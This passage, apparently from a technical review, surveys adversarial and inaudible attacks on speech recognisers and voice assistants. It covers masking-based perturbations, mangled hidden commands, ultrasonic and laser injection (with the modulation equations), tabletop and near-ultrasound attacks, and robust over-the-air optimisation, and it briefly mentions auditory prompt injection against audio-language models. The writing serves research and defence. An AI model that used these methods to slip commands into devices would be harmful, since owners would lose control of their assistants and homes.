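H is the masking threshold, D is the current level of the perturbation, and λ is how far the perturbation may exceed the threshold, all in decibels. The attack scales the gradient by how much the perturbation can still grow within this limit. Where the perturbation has reached the limit, the scaled gradient is zero and the perturbation stops growing.

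The thresholds made the attack harder. Part of the loss could be recovered by first finding the places in the recording where the sounds of the target sentence fitted best. With 500 steps, the results were:

| Version of the attack | WER against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.4% | 11.6 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20 | 64.3% | 7.0 dB |
| Thresholds, λ = 20, better timing | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |

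With up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact target in 91 to 98 of 100 attempts, depending on the allowance and on whether the recording was speech or music.

In their measurements, a higher SNR did not always mean a less audible perturbation. The average SNR was 21.8 decibels with λ at 20 and 19.4 with λ at 0, the stricter setting, so the perturbation was stronger at 0. Yet in speech it exceeded the masking thresholds by 3.1 decibels at 0, compared with 5.5 at 20, because more of its energy was in places where the original sound covered it.

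Schönherr and colleagues tested their altered recordings on people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room. Twenty-two listeners typed out what they heard, with a word error rate of 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones. Nobody made out a hidden command. In a second test, 30 listeners rated the quality of altered recordings from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. The researchers excluded three listeners for unreliable ratings. The rest almost always gave the original 100 and usually rated the altered versions lower, although they preferred those made with masking thresholds to those made without. Only one recording, of birdsong, often scored above 80 after the attack. The perturbations left the words clear, but most of the altered recordings could be distinguished from the original.

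### Qin and colleagues' two-stage attack

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer. They attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser with a loss that has two parts:

ℓ = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

The first part measures how far the recogniser's output for the altered recording x + δ is from the target sentence y. The second measures how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold. At each frequency k, it is:

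max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)

Here p_δ is the level of the perturbation and θ_x is the threshold. If the threshold is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 46 decibels adds a penalty of 6, while one of 35 decibels adds nothing. Making an already masked sound quieter therefore does not reduce the penalty.

To find the threshold, Qin and colleagues analysed the original recording in overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second. They looked for spectral peaks that were loud enough to hear and stronger than the frequencies close to them. Each peak raises the threshold at surrounding frequencies, and this effect weakens with distance from the peak. The final threshold combines these effects with the ear's sensitivity in silence.

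Minimising both parts of the loss from the beginning was difficult, because a perturbation large enough to fool the recogniser is hard to push below the threshold. The attack therefore has two stages. The first ignores masking and works like Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a uniform limit that gradually tightens. The second removes that limit and penalises audible sound, with α starting at 0.05. α rises every 20 steps if the recogniser still outputs the target, and falls every 50 steps if it does not. In this stage the perturbation can become louder overall, as long as the original sound masks it.

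For all 1,000 audiobook recordings, the attack made Lingvo output exactly the sentence the attackers had chosen. Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6% of the original sentences without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. They excluded three who got obvious control questions wrong. Each person answered one of three questions about 20 recordings or pairs of recordings, and could replay them:

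| Question and answer counted | Baseline | Carlini–Wagner attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? "Yes" | 19% (original recording) | 66% | 23% |
| Which of the two sounds more natural? "The original" | 50% (guessing) | 82% | 66% |
| Are the two identical? "Yes" | 85% (same file twice) | 24% | 76% |

The masked attack was inconspicuous to people who heard one recording at a time, since the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. People who could compare it with the original picked the original two times out of three, but this is a demanding test, and the listeners improved slightly with practice. The same figures show that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which they had called "nearly inaudible", were obvious to most listeners.

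### Adding the echoes of a room

Qin and colleagues processed the Carlini–Wagner examples and the masked ones with software that simulates how sound reflects off the walls of a room, given its size, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. Neither type worked at all after this processing.

To make the attack more robust, the researchers picked a random simulated room at each step of the search and optimised the perturbation for the sound that would reach the microphone. They used 1,000 rooms for the search and tested the results on 100 others. The attack produced the exact target 63% of the time without the masking penalty and 50% of the time with it.

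Listeners reported noise in all the robust examples made without masking and in 83% of those made with it, but in only 6% of the original recordings. When they compared a masked robust example with the original, they identified the original 89% of the time. Qin and colleagues call these examples "imperceptible and robust", but the listeners' answers do not support "imperceptible". The perturbations also did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

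Attacks on images involve a similar trade-off. Qin and colleagues note that a perturbation needs more than 16 times as much distortion to keep working when someone photographs the altered image. They believed nobody had yet made a completely imperceptible physical attack on images either.

### How the question changes the answer

Whether people call a recording noisy seems to depend partly on what else they have just heard. In Qin and colleagues' first study, people reported noise in 19% of the original recordings, but in the study of robust attacks, they reported it in only 6%. The researchers think the obviously noisy examples in the second study made the clean ones stand out.

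In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a network that recognises single words such as "yes" and "no". They used a genetic algorithm, which needs the network's scores but not its parameters. It starts with many copies of a recording, each with different random noise. In every round, it favours the copies with higher scores for the target word, combines pairs of them and occasionally adds more noise. The attack succeeded 87% of the time within 500 rounds.

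Alzantot and colleagues changed only the eight lowest bits of some samples, so no sample could change by more than 255. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, this limit is about −32 decibels, close to Carlini and Wagner's average. Twenty-three people labelled 1,500 altered recordings, giving the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. Alzantot and colleagues concluded that the noise mostly left human perception unchanged. But they had asked only which word people heard, and people can recognise a word like "yes" while also hearing a hiss. They also reported no results for unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes came from the noise.

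*SirenAttack* (2019) reports that listeners recognised 93.5% of the original recordings and 92.0% of the altered ones, so the attack barely affected their understanding. But 38.5% of listeners thought the altered recordings were a little noisy, and another 10.5% called them noisy.

Vadillo and Santana gave the same 18 people three tasks. The listeners first named the command in each recording, and were correct for 96% of altered recordings and 92% of originals. They then rated how natural each recording sounded, giving one of the two highest ratings to 65.5% of the originals but only 33% of the altered recordings. Finally, they took an ABX test, in which they heard the original and the altered version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would give 50%. The listeners were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones.

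These perturbations had no effect on people in the naming task, but they were obvious in the ABX test unless the original was loud. Even for loud recordings, the evidence that people could not hear them is limited, because it is based on only 36 answers and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%.

Some studies test separately whether listeners notice a perturbation and whether they understand the hidden command. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played each of six examples three times to 25 people. They first asked whether anything sounded abnormal, then revealed that the recording contained a voice and asked for any words people could hear, and finally offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the examples, only one or two people picked the right phrase, compared with about three expected from random guessing.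 This is good evidence that the command was unintelligible, but it does not show that people failed to notice the noise.

*PhantomSound* (2023) describes a test closer to everyday use. Twenty volunteers pretended to talk to their voice assistants while a perturbation played. They could report hearing ordinary noise, hearing something strange, or understanding the perturbation. These options distinguish inconspicuous sounds from merely unintelligible ones. Some volunteers claimed to understand perturbations made of meaningless speech sounds, so it also helps to ask people what they think they heard.

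### Could a recogniser ignore what people cannot hear?

If people do not need the inaudible parts of a recording to understand it, a recogniser should not need them either. It could therefore defend against attacks by removing everything below the masking threshold before transcribing the rest. This would remove any perturbation that stayed entirely below the threshold and leave the speaker's words intact.

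Schönherr and colleagues anticipated this objection and converted their altered recordings to MP3. Kaldi no longer produced the attackers' sentence, but it did not recover the original one either, perhaps partly because it had not been trained on MP3 recordings. The researchers expected that such training would force attackers to make audible changes but would not remove the network's underlying weakness.

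Carlini and Wagner's results support this reply. Their perturbations needed an extra 15 decibels to survive MP3 compression, which would raise the average perturbation's peak to about 16% of the recording's peak, and listeners would easily notice that. Masked attacks can also exceed the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues' perturbations did so in places even at the strictest setting, and a filter that removed only inaudible sound would leave those parts behind.

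*Dompteur* (2021) bases a defence on the objection, using filters based on masking. Adversarial examples could still fool the protected recogniser, but listening tests with speech, music and birdsong confirmed that the perturbations had become audible. The objection is therefore strong against indistinguishable perturbations but weaker against inconspicuous ones, since an attacker who can no longer hide a command in a song may still be able to make it sound like poor reception.

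### How papers measured stealth in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers have partly moved away from masking. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) leaves masking out of its comparison of methods on the grounds that simple filters can remove such perturbations. Its own attack disguises the perturbation as natural room echo. The paper relies on computed measures as evidence of stealth, including an average signal-to-noise ratio of 28.6 to 30.1 decibels and a PESQ score of 3.16 for speech. PESQ is a formula that predicts how people would rate sound quality on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5.

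These numbers compare the attacked recording with a version of the original that already had an echo, so they leave out the most noticeable change, the echo itself. This is reasonable if the attack only needs to be inconspicuous, since a listener without the original may assume it was recorded in an echoing room. But the figures cannot show that the attack is indistinguishable from the original, and only listeners could confirm that the echo sounds natural.

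In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) say they want the recording to remain usable, not to make the noise truly imperceptible, and they compare the noise to the background noise of a café or street. Their attack garbles transcripts instead of producing a chosen sentence. It applies the limit of 8/255 used for images to sound on a scale from −1 to 1, together with a masking penalty, and the resulting signal-to-noise ratio is only 16 to 18 decibels.

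Zhang and colleagues asked twenty listeners to compare altered versions of four recordings with the originals. The listeners gave the altered versions an average of 4.32 out of 5 for preserving the words but only 3.01 for sound quality. Zhang and colleagues treat a score above 3 as acceptable, but with a margin of error of 0.28, the quality score is too close to 3 to show whether the sound quality was acceptable. Noise that suits a recording from a café might also seem odd in one from a quiet room.

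*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measures noticing and understanding separately. Its authors mixed ordinary speech into the soundtracks of videos to mislead a model that answered questions about them. Sixteen people rated the result at different volumes:

| Volume setting of the added speech | Ratings in which people noticed it | Ratings in which they understood every word | Attack success |
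|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The success rate was already 18.3% with the added speech muted, so speech that most people did not notice raised it by less than four percentage points. The attack became much more effective only at volumes where people usually noticed a voice.

Listener studies are too slow for an attacker's software to consult people at every step of a search. One alternative is to train a model to predict listeners' judgements. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a data set for this purpose, with 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips, each rated by at least five volunteers. The volunteers also made 45,000 choices between two altered versions of the same clip. The paper argues that existing formulas do not match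 human hearing well enough. But a model trained on music may not work for speech. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different kinds of sound will probably need different measures.

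## Commands heard as noise or not heard at all

Most of the perturbations described so far are hidden in recognisable speech or music. An attacker can instead distort a spoken command until people hear only noise, or send it in a form they cannot hear.

### Keeping only what the recogniser uses

Google's assistant used to mistake the spoken phrase "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", the phrase that wakes it. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), named after this error, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues examined whether a phone could recognise a command that people heard as noise. In one of their scenarios, a passenger in a lift ignores a strange sound from a loudspeaker, but the passenger's phone recognises it as a command and opens a harmful web page.

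A program computes the features a speech recogniser would extract from an ordinary spoken command, then turns them back into sound. The features leave out some of the original recording, so the program fills the gaps with noise. The new sound has nearly the same features as the original but lacks much of the detail that people rely on. Four settings control how much detail is lost: the length of each frame, the step between frames, the number of frequency bands and the number of values that summarise them. The researchers adjusted these by hand and submitted the results to Google's speech service, looking for sounds that kept just enough information for the service to recognise the command.

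Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tested the method in a conference room, with loudspeakers about three metres from an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4. They also paid people online to transcribe the recordings:

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, mangled version | People, normal version | People, mangled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
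| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" and failed for "call 911", which people understood more than twice as often as the phones did. For the other two commands, a phone's owner would probably understand less than the study's listeners did, because the listeners knew that the recordings contained speech, could replay them and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

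The mangled commands reached the phones at 88 decibels, against background noise of 73, so an owner would certainly hear something. They stopped working beyond 3.5 metres. Vaidya and colleagues had argued that people almost always ignore the odd electronic noises that occur even in quiet offices, but neither experiment tested whether people would ignore the mangled commands.

Carlini and colleagues also made white-box versions that listeners could not understand at all. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reports that these took at least 32 hours to generate, worked only on an older type of recogniser and needed the same loudspeaker that the attackers had used when making them.

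### Playing a command backwards in tiny pieces

Abdullah and colleagues found a much faster way to exploit the features. For each frequency, the Fourier transform produces two numbers, a and b. Many recognisers keep only the magnitude:

magnitude = √(a² + b²)

The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) each have a magnitude of 5, so the recogniser cannot distinguish them. The magnitude leaves out the phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle.

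Playing sound backwards changes the phase of each frequency but not its magnitude. The researchers therefore cut a command into pieces as short as one millisecond and reversed each piece in place. The reversals put jumps in the smooth waveform, which people hear as noise. The magnitudes match exactly only within each piece, so a 20-millisecond frame containing many reversed pieces has features that are similar but not identical to the original's. Shorter pieces sounded worse to people, but no recogniser could transcribe commands cut into pieces shorter than a millisecond.

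The paper describes three other distortions. One replaces the phases with random values, and another speeds the command up. The third adds loud tones above 8,000 hertz. These distract people, but the recogniser filters them out before it computes features.

The researchers tried their distortions on ten speech recognisers and two speaker-recognition systems, seven of them commercial, and found commands that worked on each. They needed no knowledge of the models and usually fewer than ten attempts per phrase on the commercial systems. They then played their most distorted commands to a microphone 30 centimetres away. DeepSpeech transcribed all 15, and six other recognisers transcribed 20 of 24. A version of Kaldi accounted for four of those 20, but it had failed on the first set and succeeded only with less distorted recordings.

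### How unintelligible are these commands?

Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argued that online listeners differ too much in age, hearing, first language and equipment, and that published research on hearing already explains why people struggle with such sounds. That research makes the claim plausible, but it cannot show how many people would understand a particular command. On the web page with their recordings, they warn that the audio becomes understandable as soon as a listener knows the text. An owner who does not expect a command lacks that help, but the effect shows that the words are still audible.

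Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that people often know more about what they have perceived than they can report, so asking them to write down the words can make human and machine hearing look more different than they are. They tested this with mangled commands of this kind.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, repeated the attacks on newer systems. They uploaded ten recordings of each kind to the speech services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and played them from 50 centimetres away to Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. They also calculated an intelligibility score, which estimates from the sound alone how well people would understand it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

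| Attack | Intelligibility score | Successes on three online services | Successes on five assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Voice Commands* method | 0.57 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Reversed pieces | 0.42 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Faster speech | not given | 17 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Reversed pieces and faster speech | not given | 6 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Random phases | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The online services still accepted most of the mangled commands, but the assistants rejected nearly all of them, and Siri and Bixby rejected every one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the sound loses quality as it travels through the air and because manufacturers make assistants less responsive to noisy audio to prevent accidental activation. Mangled wake phrases such as "Alexa" did not work, although "OK Google" had been the most successful command in 2016.

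The scores also suggest that the gap between human and machine hearing is narrower than the early papers implied. The only commands that scored close to zero for people also failed against machines. The commands that worked best on machines had middling scores for people, so some listeners might well have understood them.

### How a microphone makes ultrasound audible

Vaidya and colleagues did not attempt a completely silent command because they assumed it would fail, as recognisers filter out frequencies outside the range of human speech. Two years later, *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) got round the filter by sending the command as ultrasound, which is sound above the 20 kilohertz limit of human hearing. The microphone itself converts the ultrasound into an ordinary speech signal before the filter can remove it.

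The attacker starts with a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the waveform of the command. AM radio carries speech in the same way. Suppose the "command" is a single 1-kilohertz tone and the carrier is at 25 kilohertz:

s(t) = [1 + cos(2π · 1,000t)] · cos(2π · 25,000t)

This signal consists of three tones, at 24, 25 and 26 kilohertz. People can hear none of them.

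An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly, and Zhang and colleagues model the deviation with a squared term:

output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

The A term contains only the three original tones. In the B term, the identity cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x gives:

s(t)² = 0.75 + cos(2π · 1,000t) + 0.25 · cos(2π · 2,000t) + tones near 50,000 hertz

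Squaring a mixture of tones creates new tones at the differences between their frequencies. Here the differences are 1 kilohertz (25 − 24 and 26 − 25) and 2 kilohertz (26 − 24). The filter then removes everything ultrasonic, and the constant 0.75 carries no sound. This leaves the attacker's 1-kilohertz tone and a distortion at 2 kilohertz with a quarter of that tone's amplitude, or 12 decibels lower.

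For a spoken command v(t), the same steps leave a signal proportional to 2v(t) + v(t)², as the equations in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) confirm. The attacker wants the 2v(t) term, and the v(t)² term is distortion. Varying the carrier's strength by half as much would halve the wanted tone in the example and cut the distortion to a quarter, so the command would be cleaner but fainter.

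Real hardware doesn't follow this formula exactly. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400-hertz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, its output also contained tones at 800 and 1,200 hertz. A squared term can produce the 800-hertz tone but not the 1,200-hertz one, so higher powers must also contribute. With carriers below 23 kilohertz, these unwanted tones were stronger than the 400-hertz tone, and speech commands became unrecognisable.

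### Distances and limits

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems, and it worked at least partly on all of them. They counted only exact transcripts. In the table, the middle column gives the greatest distance for a command to an assistant that was already listening, and the last column gives the greatest distance for waking it:

| Device | Command | Wake phrase |
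|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

All the iPhones used Siri, so the differences between them show how much depends on the hardware. The software also made some difference. On one iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from up to 30 centimetres away, but voice search in Google's Chrome browser accepted them from only up to 16 centimetres.

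These distances required laboratory equipment that produced 125 decibels of ultrasound, measured 10 centimetres from the speaker. A smartphone using only its own speaker could attack an Apple Watch from 2 centimetres, and cheap extra hardware extended the range to 27 centimetres. Carriers of 20 and 21 kilohertz leaked some audible, cricket-like sound.

Background noise also limited the attack. "Turn on airplane mode" always worked on the watch in simulated office noise but only 30% of the time in street noise. An inaudible command must also still pass any check on the speaker's voice. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of them woke it.

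Other researchers extended the range to 7.62 metres with LipRead, an attack that divided the command's frequencies among several speakers, according to *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The attack needed a clear path to the device.

### Through tabletops, by laser and from ordinary speakers

SurfingAttack sends the ultrasound through a table instead of the air. A small transmitter fixed under the tabletop makes the surface vibrate, and the vibrations reach the microphone of a phone lying on top. Books or cups that would block ultrasound in the air have little effect on the attack.

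The table also distorts the command, because different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds. In a thin board, speed increases roughly with the square root of frequency. The 26-kilohertz tone in the earlier example would travel about 4% faster than the 24-kilohertz tone, so the command's frequencies get further out of sync the farther they travel.

Liu and colleagues designed an attack that compensates for this drift and compared it with SurfingAttack on six phones: the iPhone 12 and 13, Samsung's Galaxy S6 and S24, Huawei's Mate X6 and Google's Pixel 3. Their attack woke the assistants at median rates above 89.8%, while SurfingAttack reached no more than 74%. Both attacks were completely reliable up to 55 centimetres. The table gives the distance at which each attack still succeeded half the time:

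| Tabletop | SurfingAttack | Attack by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 110 cm | 158 cm |
| Glass | 95 cm | 145 cm |
| Plastic | 55 cm | 127 cm |
| Steel | 49 cm | 121 cm |
| MDF (fibreboard) | 45 cm | 113 cm |

The researchers had trained their system on the same tabletop materials, so an unfamiliar table might shorten these distances. Thickness also reduced the attack's success rate, which fell from 84% on a 10-millimetre wooden board to about 33% on a 20-millimetre one, even at the higher of two power levels.

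Liu and colleagues' attack also imitated the owner's voice from a recording of about five seconds, which makes its high activation rates surprising. When Wang and colleagues played cloned voices aloud in 2023, no clone made from a short sample woke Siri or Bixby, and even the best method, trained on many recordings, failed at least half the time. Voice cloning may have improved in the two years between the studies. Liu and colleagues also tested only five speakers, so their result needs repeating before concluding that voice checks no longer help.

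Light Commands needs no sound. The attacker points a laser at the microphone and varies the beam's brightness with the waveform of the command, and the microphone responds as it would to changing air pressure. The attack does not depend on the squared term, because the brightness follows the waveform directly. Liu and colleagues cite a range of 110 metres, far longer than that of any of the ultrasonic attacks, but the equipment is expensive and the beam needs a clear path to the microphone.

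NUIT, short for "near-ultrasound inaudible trojan", is less demanding because it uses frequencies of roughly 16 to 20 kilohertz, which the speakers in ordinary phones, laptops and televisions can produce. The attacker can put a command in the soundtrack of a video or send it during an online call, without placing any equipment near the victim. The command can even play through the speaker of the phone it targets.

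Zhang and colleagues avoided carriers between 18 and 20 kilohertz because children can hear them. They also expected any carrier below 20 kilohertz to work poorly, because the filter lets it through and it interferes with the recovered speech. NUIT shows that such carriers can still work.

### Have manufacturers fixed the problem?

The most direct fix would be a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues singled out the iPhone 6 Plus for having a microphone that resists the attack well. Not all of Apple's later phones kept this resistance, as results for the iPhone 7 Plus, 12 and 13 show. The Galaxy S24 and the Mate X6, both released in 2024, also accepted commands sent through a table, so some phones still had the weakness at least seven years after DolphinAttack was published.

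A filter placed before the amplifier would remove some of the ultrasound before the amplifier could convert it. But according to *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes a different hardware defence, commercial microphones are difficult in practice to modify or fit with external filters. A software update can only look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recording, such as the squared-voice distortion, because it cannot change the response of microphones that people already own.

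### Has any model been fooled?

An ultrasonic command that a recogniser transcribes correctly is hard to call an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to make a model err.

One way to test such cases is to ask how a person would interpret the data that the model receives. A person still sees a panda in the altered panda image, so the network's answer is wrong. Someone who listened to the microphone's output during an ultrasonic attack would probably hear the command, so the transcript is right. A better recogniser would not stop the attack and might make it more reliable by coping better with the distortion. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) accordingly classifies DolphinAttack as a hardware-level attack and puts adversarial examples in a separate machine-learning category.

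The argument for calling a silent command an adversarial example starts from the owner's point of view. The owner bought a whole device, microphone included, that takes in sound from the room and acts on it. The room sounds silent but the device opens the garage door, because the attacker designed the signal to exploit the difference between what a person hears and what the machine picks up. If the "model" includes everything from the air to the transcript, it has made a mistake that no person would notice.

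Ultrasonic and laser commands are better described as attacks on the sensor than as adversarial examples, though they are equally dangerous to the owner. If they counted as adversarial examples because the owner hears nothing and the door opens, a command sent over a hacked network connection would count too. They also need a different defence, because training a recogniser to resist perturbations would not stop it from transcribing a clear command.

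Mangled commands are harder to classify as adversarial examples. Gong and Poellabauer argue that *Cocaine Noodles* and *Hidden Voice Commands* do not strictly involve them, because the sounds do not resemble legitimate speech and the owner may notice something odd. Carlini and colleagues, however, presented their work as an attack on machine learning. They defined a set of sounds that people would not recognise as speech and searched it for one that the recogniser would transcribe as the command.

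Gong and Poellabauer are right that a loud, strange noise does not meet the definition of an adversarial example. Whether the recogniser has made a mistake depends on the listening tests. The transcript is arguably wrong if people cannot find any words in the sound even when they know what to listen for. But if they hear the words as soon as someone tells them the text, the recogniser has correctly transcribed distorted speech that they could not make out without help.

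An attacker can also combine the two methods by sending a perturbation as ultrasound. The microphone adds it to the owner's speech and the recogniser gets the words wrong, so both the sensor and the model fail. Liu and colleagues use the same combination as a defence, in which the phone plays an ultrasonic perturbation meant to make the recogniser misinterpret an attacker's hidden command.

### Shrunken pictures and invisible light

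The ultrasonic command has a close counterpart in attacks on image classifiers. Many classifiers accept pictures of only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink larger ones first. The simplest method keeps some pixels and ignores the rest, so a picture of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels loses all but one pixel in a hundred. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can replace just those with the pixels of a different, smaller picture. A person looking at the full-sized image sees the original scene with some faint speckling, but the classifier receives only the attacker's picture and labels it correctly.

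In both cases, a step before the model turns detail that people miss into content that the model uses. The microphone converts inaudible frequencies into audible ones, and the resizing software converts scattered pixels into a whole picture. The test of showing a person the model's input gives the same answer as well:

| Attack | What a person perceives | What a person would find in the model's input | The model's output |
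|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation added to speech | The original speech | The original speech | The attacker's sentence |
| Mangled command | Noise | Noise, or distorted speech if they know the text | The command |
| Ultrasonic or laser command | Nothing | The command, somewhat distorted | The command |
| Image-resizing attack | The original picture | The attacker's picture | The label for the attacker's picture |

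The image problem is much easier to fix. Software can average each block of 100 pixels instead of picking one. A single altered pixel can then change the result by at most 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, and the hidden picture disappears.

Attacks on camera sensors do not fit neatly into one row of the table. Many cameras respond to some near-infrared light, which is invisible to people, so an infrared lamp can put a bright spot in the recorded image. Many also read an image row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for the eye to follow can leave stripes across it. Both attacks exploit a flaw in the sensor, just as ultrasonic commands exploit a flaw in the microphone. But a person would still recognise a stop sign in a striped picture, so a classifier that labels it as something else has also made a mistake, unlike a speech recogniser that correctly transcribes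 an ultrasonic command.

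## Attacks played through the air

Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output any sentence they chose, but only by feeding it an altered audio file directly. An attack on a device in someone's kitchen has to still work after a loudspeaker plays the recording and the device's microphone records it again. This is called an over-the-air attack, and it is difficult because the effect of a faint perturbation depends on its exact shape, which changes at every step between the file and the recogniser.

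### From the file to the recogniser

Loudspeakers do not reproduce all frequencies equally. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured a pair of desktop speakers and found that the output was clearly weaker at frequencies below 50 hertz, which would weaken any part of a perturbation in that range. Loudspeakers also add electronic noise. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out that this noise may depend on the frequencies in the recording, so an attacker cannot measure it by playing silence.

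The room then adds echoes and background noise, and the microphone, which has its own uneven frequency response, adds more noise.

Timing is uncertain too. The recogniser may start its first frame at any point in the recording, so its frames rarely line up with those in the attacker's calculation. The problem is worse if the attacker wants to change what a live speaker says, because they do not know when that person will speak. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu and colleagues list synchronisation among the difficulties that attacks on images do not have.

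### A room with two echoes

A room impulse response is the signal a microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single, extremely short click. The click arrives first by the direct path and then again as a series of echoes. Every sample of a longer sound produces the same pattern, scaled by the size of that sample, and the microphone records the sum:

recorded(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + h(2) · x(n − 2) + …

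Here x is the sound played and h is the impulse response. This operation is known as convolution.

Suppose a room produces only two echoes. The first travels 34 centimetres farther than the direct sound, so it arrives one millisecond later, at half the strength. The second arrives after two milliseconds, at a quarter of the strength. At 16,000 samples a second, one millisecond is 16 samples:

recorded(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 16) + 0.25 · x(n − 32)

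Suppose a perturbation contains two equally strong tones, at 500 and 1,000 hertz. The first echo arrives one millisecond late, which is half a cycle of the 500-hertz tone, so it partly cancels that tone, while the second echo reinforces it. The result is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 times the original strength. Both echoes of the 1,000-hertz tone arrive in step with the direct sound, giving 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times the original strength. The higher tone is now more than twice as strong as the lower one.

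If someone moves the device so that both delays halve, the 1,000-hertz tone drops to 0.75 and the 500-hertz tone rises to about 0.9. A perturbation that worked in the first position may therefore fail in the second.

Real impulse responses contain thousands of values and are often summarized by the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports times of 0.64 to 0.80 seconds for an office, a meeting room and a lecture room. The paper discounts an earlier attack that worked in an anechoic chamber, a laboratory room that absorbs echoes, because playing a sound there is much like feeding in the file directly.

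### Optimising for many rooms at once

An attacker who knew the exact impulse response could include it in the optimisation. But the response depends on the walls, the furniture, the people present and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so it is almost impossible to predict. Attackers therefore look for one perturbation that works in many rooms on average:

minimise E[loss(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t)]

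The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, w is random background noise and t is the target sentence. E is the average over many impulse responses and noise samples. This method is called expectation over transformation.

Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 0.1 in the first room and 5 in the second, while another has a loss of 0.9 in both. An attacker who considered only the first room would choose the first perturbation. Its average loss over both rooms is 2.55, so an attacker who minimised the average would choose the second.

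The gradient is easy to compute through the convolution because each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the samples played. The main choice is which rooms to include. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma used 615 impulse responses recorded in real places. Schönherr and colleagues simulated box-shaped rooms, as Qin and colleagues had done a year earlier, and switched to a new room after every ten gradient steps. Protopopov combined the gradients from more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, which probably accounts for much of the 11.5 hours of computing.

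Yakura and Sakuma also limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz and added random noise during the optimisation. They tested these measures separately with the phrase "hello world". The frequency limit and the noise made the attack work without impulse responses, but the perturbation then had more than twice the power of the music. Adding the impulse responses made it about 14 to 16 decibels quieter.

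### Whole sentences hidden in recordings

Yuan and colleagues attacked Kaldi with altered songs. For each frame of sound, Kaldi estimates which small part of a phoneme is most likely. The researchers noted the sequence of parts that a spoken command produced, then altered a song until Kaldi found the same sequence in it. While altering the song, they added random noise to imitate the effects of different loudspeakers and microphones, but they did not model echoes.

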